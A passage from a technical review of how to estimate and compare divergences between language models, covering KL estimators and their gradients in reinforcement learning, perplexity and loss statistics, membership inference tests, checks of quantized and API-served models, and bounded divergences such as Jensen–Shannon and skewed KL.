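Amini and colleagues also state a theorem that Rao–Blackwellization cannot increase the variance of the estimate for a whole text. This does not hold in general, because random differences at two positions can cancel, and averaging can remove one but not the other. Suppose p starts a text with "a" or "b", each with probability 0.5, while q gives them probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. After "a", the models agree. After "b", p always writes "c", to which q gives probability 0.25. Both of p's texts then have probability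 0.5 under p and 0.2 under q, so k1 is always log 2.5, or 0.916, and has zero variance. The Rao–Blackwellized estimate is 0.223 for the text starting with "a" and 1.609 for the other. The published proof leaves out the covariances between positions because it treats them as if they came from independent texts.

In the film-review experiment, the estimator had a spread of 0.11, compared with 0.16 for k1. Doubling the number of samples would reduce k1's spread by about as much. The estimator also consistently had the lowest spread across prompts.

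Amini and colleagues then used each approach to estimate the gradient of the divergence while training models for positive sentiment. Over five runs, the results varied widely with ordinary sampling but were similar with Rao–Blackwellization. They also trained 18 models with each approach, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Rao–Blackwellized training produced 76% of the models that no other model beat on both reward and divergence, and 95% of those with a divergence below 5 nats. Both shares were statistically significant, though the experiments covered only one small model and one task.

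An exact sum takes only modest extra computing time, because a model has to calculate logits for the whole vocabulary anyway to generate a token. Memory is a greater obstacle. Zhang and Ba (*EMA Policy Gradient*, 2026) note that exact sums in training require storing the full set of logits at every position for both models. With 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary and two bytes per logit, a text of 10,000 tokens takes 3 gigabytes per model. They therefore sum exactly over only the most probable tokens and sample one of the others.

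Rao–Blackwellization removes the noise from sampling the next token, but not from sampling the contexts. Suppose that after S the two models differ by 0.5 nats per token for a thousand tokens. S has a probability of 0.0001, so this difference of 500 nats adds 0.05 nats to the true divergence. In 90% of runs of 1,000 texts, S never appears and the estimate omits this part. When S appears once, it adds 0.5 nats to the estimate. Summing over the vocabulary can show that S is possible, but only a text that contains S can show what the models would write after it, which matters for estimating rare behaviours.

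### Text from another model

These estimators all require texts that p wrote. In reinforcement learning, the texts often come from a slightly older copy of the model, because developers generate them in large batches and then update the model several times on each batch. If another model, μ, wrote the texts, each value needs an importance weight, p(y)/μ(y), which corrects for how much more or less often p would have written y:

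KL(p‖q) = the average, over texts y from μ, of (p(y)/μ(y)) · log p(y)/q(y).

Amini and colleagues weight the Rao–Blackwellized estimate in the same way.

The weights have the same weakness as the ratio in k3. A text that p generates much more often than μ does has a very large weight but is usually missing from the sample. Small differences also compound, because the weight of a text is the product of the weights of its tokens. By the rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis, the sample must contain about exp(KL(p‖μ)) texts. If p has moved 0.001 nats per token away from μ, the divergence over a thousand-token text is 1 nat, and the sample must contain about three texts for each prompt. At 0.01 nats per token, the divergence is 10 nats, and the sample must contain about 22,000.

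Standard errors are unreliable here too. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that rare, very large weights dominate the mean squared error, which can be infinite even when the KL divergence is finite. *Ordered Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the weights by a tail index k. The probability that a weight exceeds w falls roughly as w^(−1/k), and the variance is finite when k is below 1/2.

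According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), practitioners often weight each token separately or leave out the weights, because weights for whole texts are so noisy. Weighting each token separately corrects for the older model's choice of that token, but the contexts still come from the older model.

Truncated sampling creates a further problem: if the older model generated its texts with top-p sampling, the discarded tokens had no chance of appearing, and reweighting the samples cannot restore them. The DeepSeek-V3.2 report (DeepSeek, 2025) describes saving the list of tokens kept after truncation at each step and applying the same list to the current model during training, so that both models choose from the same tokens.

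Without weights, k3 does not estimate KL divergence on text that wasn't sampled from p. It is unbiased only because r averages 1 over draws from p, and this is generally false for draws from another source. If the tokens in the S example were sampled from q, k3 would average about 398 nats, whereas KL(p‖q) is 0.222 and KL(q‖p) is 1.34. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, the result on such tokens is still non-negative but estimates neither divergence. The same is true on a fixed corpus of human writing, though k1 is still the difference between the log probabilities that the two models give to the text.

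### Errors in the gradient

To keep p close to q during training, developers need the gradient of the divergence with respect to the model's parameters. An estimator can be right about the value of the divergence and wrong about its gradient. A change in the parameters alters the estimate k for a given text, and it also alters how often p writes that text:

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇log p(y)].

If a developer adds k to the training loss, standard software computes only the first term, because it treats the sampled texts as fixed. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out what this term gives for each estimator:

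| Estimator in the loss | Gradient for a sampled token | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | ∇log p | Zero |
| k2 | log(p/q) · ∇log p | Gradient of KL(p‖q), as intended |
| k3 | (1 − q/p) · ∇log p | Gradient of KL(q‖p), the reverse direction |

The gradient of k1 averages zero because probabilities always sum to 1, so putting k1 in the loss adds noise without keeping p close to q. k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence, but its gradient is correct on average. The gradient of k3 has two parts, and the part without the factor q/p also averages zero. In the other part, q/p turns an average over p into an average over q, which gives the gradient of the divergence with p and q swapped. GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method, uses k3 in its loss in this way.

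Rare tokens make the k3 gradient noisy as well. Each appearance of S has a weight of about 2,000 in it, compared with 7.6 in the correct gradient. DeepSeek reports that tokens of this kind receive "disproportionately large, unbounded weights", which make updates noisy and training unstable. Its correction multiplies k3 by the ratio of the current model's probability to that of the older model that generated the text:

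corrected k3 = (p/p_old) · (q/p − 1 − log q/p).

The product contains the terms q/p_old and −p/p_old. The first does not depend on the current parameters, and the gradient of the second cancels against part of the gradient of (p/p_old) · log p/q. What remains is

(p/p_old) · log(p/q) · ∇log p,

which is the k2 gradient with an importance weight. The weight on S falls from about 2,000 to 7.6 if the two copies of the model agree. Zhang and Ba obtain a similar estimator, which they call K3++, and point out that the factor matters even when the current model wrote the text. Its value is then exactly 1, but its gradient is not zero. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes another repair, "k3+", which reports the value of k3 but trains with the gradient of k2. That gradient also becomes biased when an older model wrote the text and no weight corrects for it.

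These errors matter more when the models are further apart. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, where the divergence stayed small, and found that k3 in the loss gave about the same trade-off between reward and divergence as the correct gradient. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large divergence. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced KL(p‖q), while k3 made little progress.

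The other way to apply a KL penalty is to subtract the estimate from the reward, which makes the software compute the second term of the gradient instead of the first. For k1 the first term averages zero, so the second is the whole gradient. Shah and colleagues compared both placements by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics:

| | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
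| k1 | Correct gradient, stable | Biased, sometimes unstable |
| k3 | Biased, partial or complete collapse | Biased, stable |

Of the two stable options, k1 in the reward gave better results. With a weak penalty, Qwen's scores averaged 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions unlike its training data. Llama's larger gain was on mathematics. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) tested the estimators on models that do not generate text strictly from left to right. With whole-text estimates, k3 made training unstable, k1 fell far below zero as the model drifted from its reference, and k2 remained stable.

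Researchers agree less about whether the correct gradient for whole texts is the best one to use. It penalizes each token for the divergence of everything that follows, whereas a token-level gradient counts only the divergence at that position. Tang and Munos found that the whole-text gradient reduced the divergence faster, and Shah and colleagues' best option also uses it. Zhang and Ba argue against it for long chains of reasoning. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions using a search engine, an existing method with a whole-text penalty averaged 10.6% accuracy, while GRPO averaged 31.2%. Shah and colleagues limited answers in their main experiments to 1,024 tokens, so text length may explain part of the disagreement.

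Results from Zhang and Ba also complicate the case against k3's reversed direction. When they summed exactly over the most probable tokens, penalizing KL(q‖p) gave an average accuracy of 42.3%, compared with 36.4% for KL(p‖q). Adding a term that encouraged more varied output eliminated the difference.

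## Scoring fixed text: perplexity, training-data detection and model checks

The estimators in the previous section need text that one of the two models wrote. Running both models on a reference corpus, a fixed body of text such as a set of Wikipedia articles, and comparing the probabilities they give it is often easier. Neither model has to generate anything, and the same corpus works for any number of models. But each token is then weighted by how often it occurs in the corpus, and human writing contains tokens that neither model would write.

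### What the average log ratio measures

Call the source of the text d. Since log p/q = log d/q − log d/p,

average of log p/q over text from d = KL(d‖q) − KL(d‖p).

The average is positive if p is closer to the source than q is. It is zero if both are equally far from it, however much they differ from each other. When p itself wrote the text, the second term vanishes and the average is KL(p‖q), which is why k1 works there. (k3 has no such meaning on text from elsewhere.)

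Nobody knows d for human writing, so nobody can compute either divergence on its own. The average loss (−log p) over the tokens of the text estimates the cross-entropy, which equals the entropy of the source plus KL(d‖p). The entropy of the source is the same for both models. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, so an average loss of 3 nats gives a perplexity of about 20.

KL(p‖q) weights each token by p, but on fixed text the weight does not depend on either model. Suppose p gives 999 tokens of a 1,000-token text a log probability 0.01 nats higher than q does. The remaining token is a misprint, and p gives it a probability of 1 in 10 billion while q gives it 1 in 100,000. The misprint contributes −11.5 nats to the total log ratio and the other tokens contribute 10.0, so q has the lower perplexity. Deleting one character from the text could reverse this result, which depends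 on two tail probabilities that neither model's training data gave much basis for estimating.

Perplexity averages over tokens, so it can also hide differences between models. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. The quantized models' token log probabilities looked like the originals' with symmetric noise added, and such noise largely cancels in perplexity. The noise cannot cancel completely on text that the original model generated, because the average log ratio of the original's probabilities to the quantized model's is then a KL divergence, which is positive when the models differ.

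### Mean, median and 95th-percentile loss

When a few losses are extreme, a natural response is to report the median as well as the mean. In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of statistic affects model selection. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B for 12 epochs (passes over the data) on questions about 120 invented facts, and tested it on new phrasings. Between epochs 4 and 12, the mean loss on the expected answers rose by 60%, from 0.216 to 0.346 nats, and the 95th percentile rose from 1.01 to 1.49. Accuracy fell only from 87.7% to 84.8%.

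The 20 highest losses at epoch 12 came mostly from fill-in-the-blank phrasings. Given "Complete: Above Nimbusglade floats" followed by a blank, the model assigned a higher probability to a question mark than to the expected "Skyhold". It correctly answered differently phrased questions about the same facts, so the rise in mean loss overstated how much it had forgotten.

The median was no better for deciding when to stop training. Its correlation with the failure rate over the 12 epochs was 0.84, compared with 0.27 for the mean, but this high correlation probably reflects the large improvement in the first few epochs. The median kept falling after accuracy peaked and would have selected epoch 12, whereas the mean and the 95th percentile both selected epoch 4, the most accurate.

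In a second experiment, comparing models by the median did identify the better one. Guo and colleagues trained a 34-million-parameter teacher on simple children's stories, then trained students of the same size to imitate it. Some students learned from the teacher's whole next-token distribution. Others learned only from its most probable tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. Claude Sonnet 4 rated 200 story continuations from each model on a scale from 1 to 5.

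| Model | Mean loss | Median loss | 95th percentile | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 5.57 | 2.01 |
| Student, whole distribution | 1.489 | 0.632 | 5.73 | 1.92 |
| Student, top 15 tokens | 1.568 | 0.596 | 6.37 | 2.00 |
| Student, top 5 tokens | 1.708 | 0.525 | 7.82 | 2.06 |

The top-5 student predicted typical tokens best and rare ones worst. Tokens with a loss above 10 nats (a probability below about 1 in 22,000) made up 2.9% of the test text for this student and 0.4% for the teacher. They account for at least 0.29 nats of the student's mean loss. Selecting by mean loss would favour the teacher, while the median and the judge both favoured the top-5 student. The top-5 student's lead was statistically significant over the whole-distribution student but not over the teacher.

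Across the 15 checkpoints in the distillation group (the teacher and students), the rank correlation with the judge's rating was −0.91 for median loss and −0.19 for mean loss. Across 18 checkpoints from ordinary training, both correlations were close to −0.98. The mean and median agreed on which of two checkpoints was better in 96% of pairs from ordinary training, but in only 51% of pairs from the distillation group.

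These ratings are weak evidence that damage to the tail is harmless. The models wrote their stories at a temperature of 0.8 and sampled only from the 40 most probable tokens, so most of the tail could not appear in the text the judge rated. Guo and colleagues recommend reporting the median and the 95th percentile alongside the mean and treating disagreement between them as a warning. They still prefer the mean when the goal is accurate probabilities for rare tokens.

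### Comparing a thousand models at once

A corpus average also discards the pattern of which texts each model favours. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) uses that pattern to estimate how far apart models are. The study ran 1,018 models on 10,000 passages of about 970 bytes from the Pile, a large public training corpus, and recorded the log probability of each whole passage. For any two models,

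2 · KL(p‖q) ≈ the variance, over texts x from d, of log p(x) − log q(x).

The variance squares the differences between models, so differences that cancel in perplexity add up. An advantage that is the same on every passage contributes nothing. The formula is related to k2, which is half the squared log ratio. Each model has to be run over the corpus only once, and any pair can then be compared with simple arithmetic.

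Squaring gives great weight to passages to which one model assigns extremely low probability. If two models' log probabilities differ by 1,000 nats on one passage out of 10,000, that passage adds 50 nats to the estimated divergence. By comparison, the study estimated divergences of 7 and 29 nats between Llama 3 8B and two of its fine-tuned versions. To limit this effect, the study clipped the lowest 2% of log probabilities, replacing them with a cut-off value. The published distances therefore depend partly on that cut-off.

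The proof assumes that all the models are close to the source of the text, and it drops third-order terms in the log ratios. A divergence of 7 nats implies log ratios with a standard deviation of 3.7 nats per passage, which is not small. The formula can still hold for such differences if the log ratios are roughly normally distributed, but some models are much further apart. The nearest neighbour of codegemma-2b was about 1,650 nats away, or 2.5 bits per byte of text.

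Among 287 models with the same tokenizer, the estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with a proxy computed from individual tokens. The study had left out the five most extreme models and had no exact divergence for comparison. This evidence supports using the method to find related models more than treating the distances as measurements in nats. The map also showed that models trained on the Pile gave its text higher probabilities than expected from their benchmark scores.

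### Detecting training data from the least likely tokens

Tests for whether a particular text was in a model's training data, known as membership inference attacks, exploit the same effect. Some of them use improbable tokens on purpose. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Min-K%, which averages only the lowest log probabilities in a text:

Min-K%(x) = (1/E) · the sum of log p(xₜ | x₍<t₎) over the k% of tokens with the lowest probability,

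where E is the number of tokens in that group. With k = 20, a 100-token text gets the average of its 20 lowest log probabilities. The hypothesis is that an unfamiliar text is more likely to contain a few very surprising words, so a high score suggests that the model has seen the text.

Improbable tokens are worth examining because training on a text should affect them most. For each token in the text, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token. The slope is therefore greatest when p is near zero.

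Min-K%++ adjusts for how predictable each context is. *Gap-K%* (2026) gives the score for each token as

zₜ = (log p(xₜ | x₍<t₎) − μₜ) / σₜ,

where μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probabilities of all possible next tokens, weighted by the model's own probabilities. Min-K%++ then averages the lowest k% of these scores. Suppose the text contains a token with a probability of 0.01. If a single other token has the remaining 0.99, z is −9.9. If there are 50 tokens with probability 0.01 and 25 with 0.02, z is only −1. Min-K% would use −4.6 in both cases.

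The motivation is that training should make the observed token stand out from its alternatives. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) describes this as a reduction in the curvature of the loss around training examples. Because μₜ and σₜ are weighted by probability, the unobserved tail has little influence on them. But computing them exactly requires the model's full set of logits (*From Unfamiliar to Familiar*, 2026), whereas Min-K% needs only the probabilities of the tokens in the text.

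### How well detection works

Researchers usually score these tests by AUC, the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random text from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Many early results that looked promising came from comparisons in which the two groups of texts also differed in other ways. WikiMIA, a common benchmark, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as the training texts and articles from after 2023 as the outside texts. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier that counted words and used no language model identified 94.7% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the outside texts.

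*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) found that such model-free classifiers beat the best published attacks on eight datasets. *SoK* (2024), a review of the field, found strong differences between the two groups in six datasets. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls the reported performance "largely an artefact of how the two sets were built".

Wang and colleagues built a cleaner test from Pythia models, whose developers published the shuffled order of the training data. They took a checkpoint from late in the first pass through the data and compared texts from before that point with texts from after it. Word-counting classifiers scored about 0.50, which is chance, as expected for texts split at random. The attacks also scored close to chance across five model sizes, with Min-K% between 0.489 and 0.502 and Min-K%++ between 0.489 and 0.499. The standard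 errors were about 0.013, so the test could have missed a very weak signal but not one strong enough to be useful.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found more. They used four OLMo 2 models and matched the two groups on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. The Zlib score in their results adjusts a text's loss for how well an ordinary file compressor can shrink it.

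| Score | Pre-training data | Mid-training data | Post-training data | Overall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Min-K% | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Zlib | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Detection was also poor on OLMo 2's pre-training data, so the two benchmarks conflict less than they appear to from their headline figures. Detection succeeded mostly on curated mathematics problems. The better methods averaged an AUC of 0.88 on one such set, GSM8K, but about 0.59 on everything other than curated mathematics. Using only the least likely tokens raised the overall AUC by just 0.01 over using all tokens, and the normalization in Min-K%++ lowered it. Shi and colleagues suggest that the normalization removes part of the signal.

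Removing the matching between groups changed AUCs by up to 0.42, in no consistent direction. On web pages about mathematics, the AUC of average loss rose by 0.29 while that of Zlib fell by 0.31.

Results for the Pile also vary by type of text. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), Min-K% scored 0.51 to 0.53 on general web text and 0.74 to 0.83 on GitHub code. Code may be easier to memorize, but some of the difference could come from how the benchmark was built, since Wang and colleagues mention word-counting classifiers that reached 0.86 on some deduplicated parts of the Pile.

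*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) offers two explanations for the weak signal. Models train on most texts only about once, among a huge number of others, and many texts outside the training data overlap heavily with texts inside it. Stronger attacks compare the model with reference models, which again involves a log ratio. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many GPT-2-style reference models with up to a billion parameters. Their attack did better than chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

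Even a high AUC would not settle a dispute about a particular text. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that nobody can know a test's false-positive rate without a sample of texts that could equally well have been in the training data but were not. Such a sample usually does not exist for a published news article. *SoK* discusses planting random, unique sequences in documents as one solution. An owner who generated many sequences and published a random selection could use the unpublished ones to measure false positives. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) objects to relying on accuracy and AUC alone, and calls for a standard benchmark with several measures.

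### Checking a compressed model against the original

Checking a quantized model is easier because the auditor usually has both models and can compare their whole next-token distributions. The standard method runs both models on the same text and computes KL(original‖quantized) at every position. Unlike perplexity, this method uses the text only as context, so the log ratio of a misprint doesn't count in full.

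Dutta and colleagues showed that benchmark accuracy alone can miss changes in a model's answers. Six quantization methods changed accuracy by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the rank correlation between mean KL and the share of flipped answers was 0.98.

Improbable tokens add little to the KL divergence between an altered model and its original. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with their originals. KL over the full vocabulary was typically 0.3% larger than KL over the 64 most probable tokens with all other tokens grouped into one bucket.

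A small share of positions can dominate the mean. Suppose KL is 0.001 nats at 99.9% of positions and 10 nats at the rest. The mean is 0.011, and the rare positions supply 91% of it. The median and even the 99th percentile are 0.001 and do not reflect the rare positions, so a report also needs the maximum or a higher percentile. A KL of 10 nats at one position arises when the original model is nearly certain of a token to which the quantized model gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000. That token is in the head of the original model's distribution but in the tail of the quantized model's, so the difference can change what the model writes.

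Felicio measured this concentration with a ratio that equals 1 when every position has the same KL. It was 0.75 on Wikipedia text and 0.38 on mathematics answers. A ratio of 0.38 would result if 14% of positions shared all the divergence equally. The same mean KL therefore implies fewer changed tokens on mathematics than on ordinary prose. Felicio also compared pairs of compressed models to see whether the one with the higher mean KL had more changed tokens. When both models came from the same original and were tested on the same text, mean KL gave the wrong order in 0.2% of cases. Across different models and texts, it gave the wrong order in 10.8%.

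High percentiles do not help to choose among good copies. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, tested 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B on benchmarks such as coding and mathematics. These are the rank correlations between KL and the overall score:

| Summary of KL | Qwen, all versions | Qwen, closest to original | Devstral, all versions | Devstral, closest to original |
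|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.72 | 0.00 | −0.86 | −0.24 |
| Median | −0.69 | 0.03 | −0.86 | −0.24 |
| 90th percentile | −0.71 | 0.01 | −0.86 | −0.24 |
| 99th percentile | −0.75 | −0.11 | −0.86 | −0.21 |

KL identifies badly damaged versions but does not rank the good ones. The contrast is partly built in, because Nikolić and colleagues set the boundary of the "closest" group at a level of KL below which the correlation was not significant. Their explanation holds regardless of the boundary. If the versions disagree with the original on V of N questions, and a fraction f of those disagreements are improvements, then

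new score = original score + V · (2f − 1) / N.

Among the closest Qwen versions, KL correlated at 0.94 with the overall amount of disagreement but contained little information about f. A quantized model can differ from the original and be just as good.

The direction of the divergence also matters. If quantization added a new behavior, KL(original‖quantized) would barely increase, whereas KL(quantized‖original) would increase much more.

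### Checking a model behind an API

Customers who use a model through an API cannot inspect its weights, and the provider might replace it with a cheaper quantized version or update it without notice. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that tests based only on the text of the answers are poor at detecting quantization. Comparing log probabilities is much more sensitive, and the paper calls it the strongest software method, but the auditor needs a trusted copy of the model and an API that reports log probabilities. A determined provider might still evade the check.

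Changes over time can be detected without a trusted copy. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request a single token of output and test whether the average log probability of each reported token has shifted. They use averages because the same model often returns slightly different values for the same prompt. The test detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of existing methods.

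Prompts with several plausible next tokens should make the best tests. Raising one token's logit by a small amount δ raises its log probability by about δ(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. That is 0.7δ for a token with a probability of 0.3, but only 0.01δ for one with 0.99. The far tail does not contribute to this sensitivity, since APIs that report log probabilities usually do so only for the most probable tokens. A positive result means only that the log probabilities have moved, which a provider could cause by changing its hardware or software without altering the model.

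## Weighting by probability and using bounded divergences

Weighting each log ratio by the token's probability, as KL divergence does, nearly eliminates the influence of tokens that neither model would write. Weighting helps less with a token that only one model would write, because its contribution still depends on how small its probability is under the other model. Bounded divergences, which cannot exceed a fixed maximum, largely remove this dependence.

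### What each measure gives a single token

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

TV(p, q) = ½ · the sum over all tokens v of |p(v) − q(v)|.

It equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of tokens, so it lies between 0 and 1. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each model with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

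Since m is never less than half of p or half of q, neither log ratio can exceed log 2, and the divergence is at most 0.693 nats. Squared Hellinger distance uses square roots of probabilities and also lies between 0 and 1:

H²(p, q) = ½ · the sum over all tokens v of (√p(v) − √q(v))².

The table shows these measures for two tokens. The first is "Net-Message", the nonsensical token with the highest log ratio in the contrastive decoding example. The second is a token that p generates 1% of the time and q almost never generates.

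| Contribution of one token | "Net-Message": p = 3 × 10⁻⁹, q = 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | p = 0.01, q = 10⁻⁶ | p = 0.01, q = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log ratio, unweighted | 10.5 | 9.2 | 23.0 |
| KL(p‖q) | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.092 | 0.230 |
| Total variation | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0035 | 0.0035 |
| Squared Hellinger | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0049 | 0.0050 |

Without weighting by probability, "Net-Message" ranks above a real new habit whose probability under q is one in a million, but any of the weighted measures gives the new habit millions of times more weight than "Net-Message". Even 100,000 tokens like "Net-Message" would add only 0.003 nats to KL(p‖q).

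The last two columns describe models that behave almost identically, since nobody would notice whether q writes the token once in a million times or once in a trillion. Yet KL(p‖q) gains 0.09 nats in the first case and 0.23 in the second. Total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence hardly change between the two, and squared Hellinger distance rises by 2%.

Bounded measures also limit how much the whole tail can contribute. If the tokens outside both models' heads have at most 0.1% of the probability under each model, they add at most 0.001 to total variation or squared Hellinger distance, and less than 0.0007 nats to Jensen–Shannon divergence, whatever their log ratios.

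Total variation ignores proportional change. It counts a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 as much as a rise from almost nothing to 0.01, although only the second introduces a new behaviour. Jensen–Shannon divergence gives the second rise about 140 times the weight of the first, and squared Hellinger distance gives it about 200 times. These two measures are therefore better for finding new behaviour, while total variation is better for measuring how much probability has moved.

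KL divergence does limit total variation from above. Pinsker's inequality, which Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use to justify KL constraints in training, is

TV(p, q)² ≤ ½ KL(p‖q).

In the earlier example with tokens A, B and C, KL(p‖q) was 0.0269 nats, so total variation could be at most 0.116. It is 0.100. Total variation does not limit KL(p‖q), since one token with p = 0.01 can make KL(p‖q) arbitrarily large if q is small enough.

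Weighting by a probability does not always help. The chi-squared divergence weights each token's (p/q − 1)² by q, but the total is the sum of (p − q)²/q, which still divides by q. The new habit contributes about 100 when q is one in a million and 100 million when q is one in a trillion. (The variance of q/p, which made k3 noisy, is the same quantity with the models swapped.) Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, warn that low-probability tokens can dominate a chi-squared penalty for this reason, and they replace it with one based on (p − q)².

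### Weighting by p, by q or by both

The choice of weights also determines which changes a measure can miss. In the next table, one token's probability changes as described, and the other tokens keep their relative proportions. Each value is computed over the whole next-token distribution, with q as the reference model.

| Change from q to p | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) | Mean of the two | Total variation |
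|---|---|---|---|---|
| New habit, 10⁻⁶ to 0.01 | 0.082 | 0.010 | 0.046 | 0.010 |
| Lost habit, 0.01 to 10⁻⁶ | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.046 | 0.010 |
| Rare token, 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ | 0.000036 | 0.000009 | 0.000023 | 0.000010 |

Weighting by p emphasizes what the fine-tuned model has started to generate. A token it has stopped generating has almost no weight, and its loss affects the divergence only because the other tokens become slightly more probable. If the reference model q assigned probability x to a token, removing that token entirely adds only −log(1 − x) to KL(p‖q), or about 0.01 nats when x is 0.01. An auditor who wants to know whether fine-tuning has removed refusals or warnings should therefore also compute KL(q‖p), ideally on text that the reference model generated.

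When the log ratios are weighted by the average of p and q, positive and negative values can cancel. The weighted sum is ½[KL(p‖q) − KL(q‖p)], which is zero if p differs from q only by swapping the probabilities of two tokens. The mean of the two KL divergences, which is half the Jeffreys divergence, avoids this problem because each token's contribution, ½(p − q) · log(p/q), is never negative. The mean detects new and lost habits equally well, but either kind can make it arbitrarily large.

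*ToDi* (Jung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses this complementarity to train a student model q to imitate a teacher p. It shows that KL(p‖q) mainly raises probabilities that the student has set too low, while KL(q‖p) mainly lowers those it has set too high. The method therefore weights the two divergences' terms for each token by p/(p + q) and q/(p + q) respectively. Their weighted sum simplifies to (p − q) · log(p/q), which gives the Jeffreys divergence when added up over all tokens. The gradient differs from that of the Jeffreys divergence, however, because the method treats the weights as constants when computing it.

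No choice of weights makes the rare token in the last row stand out from ordinary differences elsewhere.

### Skewed KL divergence

Skewed KL keeps the form of KL divergence but mixes a little of p into the distribution it divides by:

KL_λ(p‖q) = KL(p‖λp + (1 − λ)q), with λ between 0 and 1.

The mixture is never smaller than λp, so no token's log ratio can exceed log(1/λ), which is 2.3 nats for λ = 0.1 and 4.6 for λ = 0.01. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) also bounds the divergence by (1 − λ) · KL(p‖q), which is tighter when the models are close.

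With λ = 0.1, the new habit contributes 0.023 nats whether q is one in a million or one in a trillion. With λ = 0.01, it contributes 0.046 nats in both cases. The choice of λ determines how far into q's tail a difference in probability still matters, so people who report a skewed divergence should state λ. Skewing does not change the weights, so a lost habit remains hard to see unless one also computes the divergence in the other direction.

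Lee, in *Measures of Distributional Similarity*, introduced the measure to compare nouns by the verbs that take them as objects. The probabilities came from counts in newspaper text, where many reasonable pairs never occurred, and KL divergence is undefined if q is zero where p is not. The test was to decide which of two verbs had originally appeared with a noun, using the verbs of similar nouns as evidence. Skewed KL with λ = 0.01 chose better neighbours than any of the seven other measures in the comparison, including Jensen–Shannon divergence. (Lee's α is the weight on the other distribution, so the paper gives this setting as 0.99.)

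Language models never assign exact zeros, so recent work uses skewing to stabilize training. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out in *DistiLLM* that the gradient of KL(p‖q) multiplies the gradient of q by p/q. For the new habit, this factor is 10,000 when q is one in a million, but skewing with λ = 0.1 keeps it below 9. They found that students trained with λ = 0.1 did better than those trained with plain KL. *Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation* (2026) uses skewed KL in both directions for a similar reason.

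The stability argument is weaker than it looks because, under a softmax, the gradient of q is itself proportional to q, which cancels the small denominator. When KL(p‖q) is summed over the whole vocabulary, its slope with respect to a token's logit in the student is q − p, which has an absolute value of at most 1.

Jung and colleagues' comparison also gives little support to the idea that a bounded loss trains better students. These are average scores over five instruction-following benchmarks, which measure overlap with reference answers:

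| Training loss | GPT-2, 1.5 billion to 120 million parameters | Llama 2 7B to TinyLlama 1.1B |
|---|---|---|
| KL(p‖q) | 18.12 | 24.00 |
| KL(q‖p) | 18.38 | 24.09 |
| Skewed KL(p‖q) | 17.42 | 24.01 |
| Total variation | 17.72 | 23.18 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 17.20 | 23.03 |
| Jung and colleagues' mixture | 18.66 | 24.83 |

A measure that works poorly as a training loss can still be good for comparing two finished models, because an auditor needs its value to be easy to interpret and doesn't use its gradient.

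### Ratios and probability shifts in reinforcement learning

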